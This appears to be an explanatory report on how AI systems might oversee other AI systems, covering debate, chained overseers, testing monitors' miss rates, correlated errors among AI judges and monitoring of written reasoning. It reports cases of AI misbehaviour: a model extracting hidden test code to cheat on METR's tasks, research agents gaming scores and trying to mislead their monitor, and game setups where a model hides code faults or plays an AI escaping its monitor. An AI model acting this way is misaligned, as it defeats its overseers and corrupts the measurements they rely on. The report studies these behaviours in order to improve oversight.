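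These methods can be chained, so that no single check has to cover the whole gap in ability between a person and a very capable model. People check a model that they can still judge well, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each check can use grading, critiques or debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that AI development could naturally take this form, with each generation of models judging the training of the next.

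A chain of AI overseers works only if every step is small enough and every overseer is trustworthy. If each link preserves the intended standard 95% of the time and nothing corrects failures, five links preserve it only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A flaw that a model conceals from its overseer is also likely to affect every later link.

The reply is that people can audit each link separately, using tasks with known answers, before they trust it to check the next model. Smaller steps in capability should make each link more reliable but require more links, so the best number of links depends on how quickly reliability falls as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues measured this in four games in 2025, and the next section covers their results.

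Using several weak overseers at one link does not reliably solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the methods tested for combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

### Choosing a method

These methods differ more in human time than in computing cost. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Reading a full 600-word debate takes a person about two and a half minutes, which costs 75 cents at the $18 an hour used earlier. A 30-second look at one critique costs 15 cents. The costs in the table are rough comparisons because prices depend on the models and the length of the work.

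| What somebody can verify | Method to try | Computing cost | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result itself, with tests or a formal proof | Run the tests or proof checker before using an AI overseer | Usually very low | Writing the tests or confirming the theorem |
| Separate requirements that fit in a list | AI grading | Low: about one model run per piece of work | Writing the rubric, then checking a sample of grades |
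| A fault, once someone points it out | Critique for a human judge | Low: one critic run per piece of work | Seconds to minutes per piece |
| A single fact on which the dispute depends | Debate | Moderate for one decision, high for training | Minutes per debate, or sample checks with an AI judge |
| Simpler cases, when the strong model probably has the ability already | Weak-to-strong training | High at first, low afterwards | Labelling cases and building a test with known answers |
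| The work of a model only slightly weaker than the new one | Chain of overseers | High, and repeated for each generation | An audit of every link |
| Only the outcome, years later | Expert judgement, with AI critiques as an aid | Low | Hours or days per piece |

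## Testing whether an AI supervisor is reliable

Whichever method a company chooses, it should find out how often its AI overseer is wrong before relying on it. It can do this with cases for which it already knows the right answer:

1. Define a bad action.
2. Collect known cases of bad and good actions.
3. Run the overseer on them and measure its miss rate and false alarm rate.
4. Give the same cases to the people who do the job now.
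5. Repeat the test as the supervised agent improves.

### Defining a bad action and collecting cases

The definition should be precise enough that two people who label the same action separately will usually agree. They may disagree, for example, about whether an engineer's instruction to "clean up afterwards" permits an agent to delete a colleague's old branch. The company has to settle such cases in advance, because the measured miss rate can depend heavily on the definition. OpenAI's miss rate changed a lot when it also counted less serious attacks.

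Test cases drawn from real incidents are the most realistic, but they include only actions that somebody noticed. Invented cases can fill some of the gaps, though they may be too easy. Anthropic's overseer missed a larger share of the real cases than of the invented ones. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to report the two miss rates separately.

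An agent may also do damage only some of the time. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a capable model attempted one task 32 times, succeeding in 27 runs and doing damage in five. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would have an 84% chance of seeing no damage, and one who ran it eight times would still have about a 25% chance.

No set of test cases will be complete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list every failure in advance, because they build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. A good result is therefore evidence only about failures like those in the test, and a company should add each new incident to the test set.

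### How many bad cases a test needs

Suppose a company wants to show that its overseer misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad actions. An overseer that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of catching 3,000 in a row:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If the overseer catches all 3,000, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one miss, the company needs about 4,700 cases to make the same claim.

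| Miss rate to rule out | Bad cases needed with no miss | Bad cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Anthropic's test used 52 real cases of actions that went too far. Even if the overseer had caught all of them, the test would only have shown that its miss rate was below about 5.6%. A good overseer can also fail a large test by chance. One that misses only 1 in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a test of 3,000.

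The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the overseer will handle in use. A hundred versions of each of 30 incidents make 3,000 cases, but they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. Collecting 3,000 real cases is slow. If 1 action in 10,000 is bad, finding 3,000 bad actions means checking about 30 million, and somebody has to recognise the bad ones.

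Having another AI model label cases can at best halve the number of reliably labelled cases needed, even with statistical corrections, if that model is no more capable than the one it evaluates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof of this by Dorner and colleagues. A company that needed 3,000 reliably labelled cases would still have to label at least 1,500 some other way.

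### False alarms when bad actions are rare

When bad actions are rare, even an overseer with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 1 action in 10,000 is bad, the overseer catches 90 of the 100 bad actions in a million. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good actions, or 9,999. That makes about 111 false alarms for every bad action caught.

Catching every bad action would only reduce this to 100 false alarms per true one, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to 11. When bad actions are this rare, the mix of true and false alarms a person sees depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

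A test with equal numbers of good and bad cases hides the problem, because the same overseer would raise 90 true alarms for every false one. The company has to measure the two error rates separately and then apply them to the share of bad actions it expects in actual use.

These false alarms may still be worth paying for. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 84 hours to check the alarms from a million actions. At $18 an hour, that costs about $1,500, or $17 for each bad action caught, which is cheap if a bad action costs $10,000. The greater risk is that the person stops reading carefully. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the true alarms, the company stops only 72 of the 100 bad actions, and the combined miss rate rises from 10% to 28%, which a test of the AI overseer alone would not show.

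### Comparing the overseer with people

An AI supervisor that misses 10% of bad actions is an improvement only if people miss more, and many companies don't know how many their people miss. About 200 bad cases, judged by both the AI and people, are usually enough to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. For the people, these cases should be mixed into ordinary work, because someone who knows that half the cases are bad will look harder than someone on a normal shift. With one planted case per 100 decisions, the test takes 20,000 decisions, or about 167 hours at 30 seconds each, most of it work people would have done anyway.

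It also matters whether people see the AI system's answer before they judge it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and GPT-4 chose the right one 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

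For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes on online research without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The final estimates favoured the right answer 74% of the time without the guidelines and 73% with them. Participants who simply accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, and each would have saved about 16 hours of research.

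Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information. But many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer, which is a weak inference for someone who doesn't know the subject well enough to recognise a contradiction.

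Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions with non-experts, and write that the results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly." The bias might be weaker with a stronger method such as debate, with expert judges, or with work that is easier to check. The guidelines were also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

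The same paper offers a less encouraging explanation for part of Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people with an unreliable assistant did better than either alone. On the exam questions, people exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the assistant when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone without anyone detecting a mistake, but it provides no oversight once the assistant knows more than the person about everything. The questions about long stories showed no such pattern, so the explanation doesn't cover them.

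A company running its own test should therefore compare its reviewers with a policy of accepting everything, to see whether their checking adds anything. Whoever labels the test cases should do so before seeing what the agent or the overseer concluded.

### When two checkers miss the same cases

A company may want to add a second AI checker to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

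joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same cases. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. The second checker catches only 45% of what the first one missed, instead of 90%.

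Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how much more two models agree than they would if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement,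 and it uses the probabilities that models give to each option where these are available.

Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

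Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. Goel and colleagues note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and that they showed similarity is correlated with a judge's bias, not that it causes it.

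Kim, Garg and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models again had more correlated errors. A model judging others overrated those less accurate than itself, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked right answers as wrong whenever it had made a mistake itself. A weak overseer checking a stronger agent could therefore raise many false alarms.

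#### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies also find correlated errors. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels for online shops.

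All three studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation. The last column of the table applies the correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of bad actions.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Missed by both of two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.5% |
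| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 4.2% |

Choosing a checker from another developer helps only slightly. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a difference that would reduce the joint miss rate from 5.8% to 4.1%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors remained when the model family, instruction style or training seed changed.

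The exact figures may not carry over to supervising agents. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, but many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between three models' errors in forecasting events. Some of that correlation may arise because even forecasters with no shared flaw will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

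These studies confirm that AI judges share errors, but they are weaker evidence that the problem grows with capability. The newest models in Kohli's panel date from 2025, so it is still unclear whether the trend Goel and colleagues found extends to the strongest models of 2026.

A company can measure how much two AI checkers' misses overlap by running both on the same known bad cases. If the first checker misses 30 of 300, a second with the same miss rate should catch about 27 of those 30 if their errors are independent, but only 13 or 14 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Catalini, Hui and Wu's warning about AI verifying AI depends on this overlap. If the overlap is large, a person or an ordinary software test may be a better second check than another model.

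### Repeating the test as the agent improves

A test result applies to one overseer and one version of the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how reliability changes as the capability gap grows. They used the Elo system from chess, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(opponent's lead in rating points / 400))

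Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers had 14 models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is right after three rounds of argument.
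- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and decides the result.

In each game, each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

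More capable models were better overseers in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. Extra capability hardly helped the opponent in Debate and Wargames, and in Mafia it helped the overseer more than the opponent. Backdoor Code was the worrying exception, where opponents improved faster than overseers. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to detect.

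#### What chained oversight adds

Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. They multiplied the chances of success at each step and looked for the best number of steps.

Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ratings and that the final model is rated 400 points above the first overseer. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, oversight in one step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two steps succeeds 6% of the time. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the success rate is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Under these assumptions, a chain helps only if the game favours the overseer at equal ability.

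The estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, using the ratings from the actual games and the best number of steps. Debate looks much safer than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

#### How far the games predict real supervision

These percentages are not estimates of the chance that supervision will fail in a company. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap assume the trends continue beyond the data. The models are also old now, and they tried to defeat the overseer only because they were instructed to.

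In some ways the games are harder than real supervision, because the opponent tries to win every time, whereas many of an agent's bad actions are mistakes. A company can also limit the agent's permissions, run tests and restore deleted files. In other ways they are too easy. Engels and colleagues say that the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can span many files. Backdoor Code also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an overseer would do well by flagging every program. The chain calculation treats the steps as independent, which they may not be.

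A model's general capability also doesn't fully predict how well it does a particular kind of checking. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that more capable models were mostly better at predicting experimental results, but that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, did worse than its general capability would suggest. Existing experiments on debate also do not generalise to other oversight methods, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, which proposes a common test for comparing these methods.

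The experimental design is the most useful part of the research for a company. The company can have several overseers of different ability check the work of several agents, and measure how quickly the miss rate rises as the gap in ability between agent and overseer widens. This would give it some warning before the next agent arrives, though it would still have to test that agent.

A better agent makes different mistakes, so its overseer must be tested on new cases as well as the old ones. Suppose an agent takes 80 obvious and 20 subtle bad actions in every million. Its overseer misses 5% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, or 14 of the 100. A new version of the agent takes only 20 obvious bad actions per million but still takes 20 subtle ones. The overseer now misses 11 of the 40, so its miss rate rises from 14% to about 28%, even though the overseer has not changed and fewer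 bad actions get through.

Training can produce this shift. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The new test set should therefore include fresh cases from the new agent, some found by a slow, careful audit of work the overseer had approved.

### Overseers that read the agent's reasoning

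Some overseers, including OpenAI's monitors, read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. An agent matching invoices might write in its chain of thought that two similar names may not belong to the same supplier. The finished spreadsheet would not show that doubt, so an overseer that reads the chain of thought can catch a mistake that would otherwise be hard to find.

Overseeing an agent by reading its reasoning works only if the agent writes that reasoning down in a form the overseer can follow, and if what it writes reflects what actually determines its actions. A new training method or model design can undermine either condition without changing the quality of the agent's work. The overseer may then see fewer warning signs and raise fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement in the agent's behaviour.

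*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, describes models' written reasoning as the most informative monitoring signal at present. Taylor and colleagues expect many of the properties that current oversight relies on to erode unless developers act to preserve them. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear the industry will adopt designs that eventually make models' reasoning completely opaque to people. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

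A company can measure how much its overseer depends on written reasoning by running the known cases twice, once with the agent's notes and once with only its actions. If the overseer misses 5% of cases with the notes and 30% without them, the company should plan for a 30% miss rate. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight that works where the action itself is obviously harmful. It may be enough for an agent that could delete a database, but probably not for one that could confuse two suppliers.

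They also recommend finding out which monitors are likely to fail for the same reasons. Two overseers that rely on the agent's notes will both get worse when the notes become less informative, even if different developers built the overseers. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep some of the most informative signals out of training, so that they remain an independent check. If a developer trains an agent until a monitor no longer flags its reasoning, the absence of flags is no longer good evidence that the agent is behaving well.

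## How soon AI could supervise other AI

AI overseers already approve the requests of coding agents, but there is no good evidence yet that one can reliably judge the research of a more capable system. A single date for "AI supervising AI" would therefore mean little. It is more useful to ask separately when AI could supervise:

- robots in narrow settings, such as robotaxis that request help
- agents about as capable as the overseer, on work that is easy to check
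- systems more capable than the overseer, on work that is hard to check

### Robots in narrow settings

In their letters to Senator Markey, the seven companies mention no AI overseer that answers a vehicle's requests. An AI model could plausibly answer many of the routine requests today, but there is no test of how often it would be wrong, and no strong enough reason to pay for such a test.

A company could run that test safely by having an AI overseer answer every request but sending only the worker's answer to the car. At the 3,000 requests an hour assumed earlier, the company would collect a million pairs of answers in two weeks. If the worker and the overseer each erred on one request in 1,000, and never on the same request, they would disagree about 2,000 times. An experienced worker who spent two minutes on each disagreement could settle them in about 67 hours. This comparison would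 miss requests that both got wrong in the same way, so the company would also have to audit a sample of the requests on which they agreed.

AI can be said to supervise robots once an AI overseer stays within the break-even allowance in such a test, handles a simulated power cut, and shows no rise in its error rate after people stop answering routine requests. A large operator could probably achieve this within a year or two, but low Philippine wages and better cars may give it little reason to try. AI supervision of emergencies will take longer because so few cases have been recorded.

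### Agents of similar ability on checkable work

Companies already use AI to supervise other AI. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. But these monitors don't yet have a miss rate that outsiders have confirmed and that holds when the monitored agent changes. Such a rate may be getting harder to achieve, because UK AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

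Checkable work should be the easy case, but an agent can cheat on an automatic check. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

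| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. An overseer that checked only whether the tests passed would have arrived at the last number, which is more than 20 times the first. But METR caught a good deal of cheating, and found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

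The best evidence for an early date comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this research themselves. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying harmful requests. For each failure, the process went as follows:

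1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
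5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined the scores from different benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 60%.

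The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap by Anthropic's account. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more fairly.

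For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic also says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

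The people could not try out an idea, see its score and improve it, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them. Cost favours that arrangement, since five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 plus computing, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

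Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the agents, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. No cheating attempt became a reported result. This is a real example of AI supervising an equally capable AI, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor may well have shared the agents' blind spots because it was the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but adds that this might not be true of future models.

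An AI overseer would be convincing if it outperformed the people who now do the job in a test with planted bad actions. An outsider would need to run the test, then repeat it with the agent's reasoning hidden from the overseer and again on the next agent. AI overseers could reach that point soon for code that has thorough tests. Other work will need its own tests, so AI supervision will probably arrive one task at a time.

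### Systems more capable than their overseer

So far, AI has supervised more capable systems only in experiments. The experiment closest to real use is another part of the study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

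This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%. Most importantly, it did not have to judge whether Opus 4.8 was behaving well, because the audit did that. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one when something else judges the stronger model's behavior.

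Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

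The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

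The AI reviewers in this study are more relevant to supervision than the papers the agents wrote. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The reviewer found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later criticised, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

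The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The study is still good evidence that success on benchmarks doesn't automatically carry over to research without benchmarks.

A better test of oversight would give an AI reviewer a mixture of strong and flawed research that it had never seen, some of it by a more capable agent. To pass, the reviewer would have to separate the two about as well as specialists do, keep doing so as the capability gap widened, and cope with agents that tried to mislead it. Researchers can score the reviewer only where specialists know the right answer, so even a pass would show little about whether AI can oversee systems whose work no specialist can judge. There is no sound basis for predicting when AI could do that.

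### Targets and forecasts

Companies and researchers rarely give dates when they write about AI oversight. Anthropic writes that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, but it doesn't say when. Taylor and colleagues give probabilities, but their time limit is the full automation of AI research rather than a particular year. When they call a threat to oversight "likely", they mean a 55–75% chance that it becomes as severe as they describe by then.

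In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The target is for doing research, not supervising it. The two abilities could arrive years apart, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did the engineering well but judged their own results badly. March 2028 is therefore more useful as a date by which better oversight may be needed than as a forecast that it will exist.

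Forecasts of general AI don't show when AI could supervise other AI either, because that depends on whether overseers improve faster than the systems they supervise. Specialists also find it hard to predict much simpler things. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they did not.

### Whether to trust the first link

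Anthropic's argument for using AI in alignment research is partly that agents could try very many ideas. Its post on automated alignment researchers suggests that if they can do this cheaply, they may not need a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising. Evaluating the results would then be the harder problem. Anthropic hopes that agents will also find better ways to train strong models under weak supervision, and that these methods could produce agents able to judge work that is hard to score.

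In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a more specialised overseer. The research organisation Transluce would train a model first on a large collection of experiments on the AI system it will oversee, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. People could ask it, for example, whether that system has a goal it would not disclose. The model might oversee the system well without matching its general ability, but for now it is only a plan.

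The most careful criticism comes from *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It argues that the plan could fail even if the agents are honest. Each generation of agents would help assess the safety of the next, which requires judgements that people make unreliably, such as how well a test result predicts behaviour in real use and how strong many pieces of evidence are when combined.

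Suppose ten studies by AI agents all conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. The agents share training data and methods, so they quite likely share hidden assumptions too. The paper adds that debate and similar methods do not yet have a good way to combine such evidence.

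The critics disagree about how hard the problem is. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation, debated the subject with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that aligning systems far more capable than people is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

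Paul Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving, is also worried. In lectures in November, he argued that penalising an AI model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

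The laboratories' best reply is that people can't do the checking alone. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, and were not sure how far to trust the results. Without AI overseers, most agent work would realistically go unsupervised. The critics accept that human research contains errors too.

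Critics can answer that this is a good reason to use AI to search records, but a poor one for letting it decide whether the next model is safe. Later work corrects mistakes in most fields, but here a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. That reply seems right for the most consequential decisions, though it is much weaker for everyday work that a company can undo.

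### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

A third group wants independent people to work inside the laboratories, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the point about timing is sound. METR also wrote in June that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

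The laboratories have begun to allow this. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

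Independence is the main difficulty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions. The companies also choose their evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

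Outside evaluators may also end up relying on AI, as METR's investigators did. The investigators even had to ask OpenAI, the company they were investigating, to raise the limit on how much text they could process per minute. But some of the most useful checks involve little reading. An evaluator with the right access could have learned just by asking that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the break-in. Evaluators could also publish how often a laboratory's AI overseer misses planted cases, which would give the laboratory's customers a figure that did not come from the developer.
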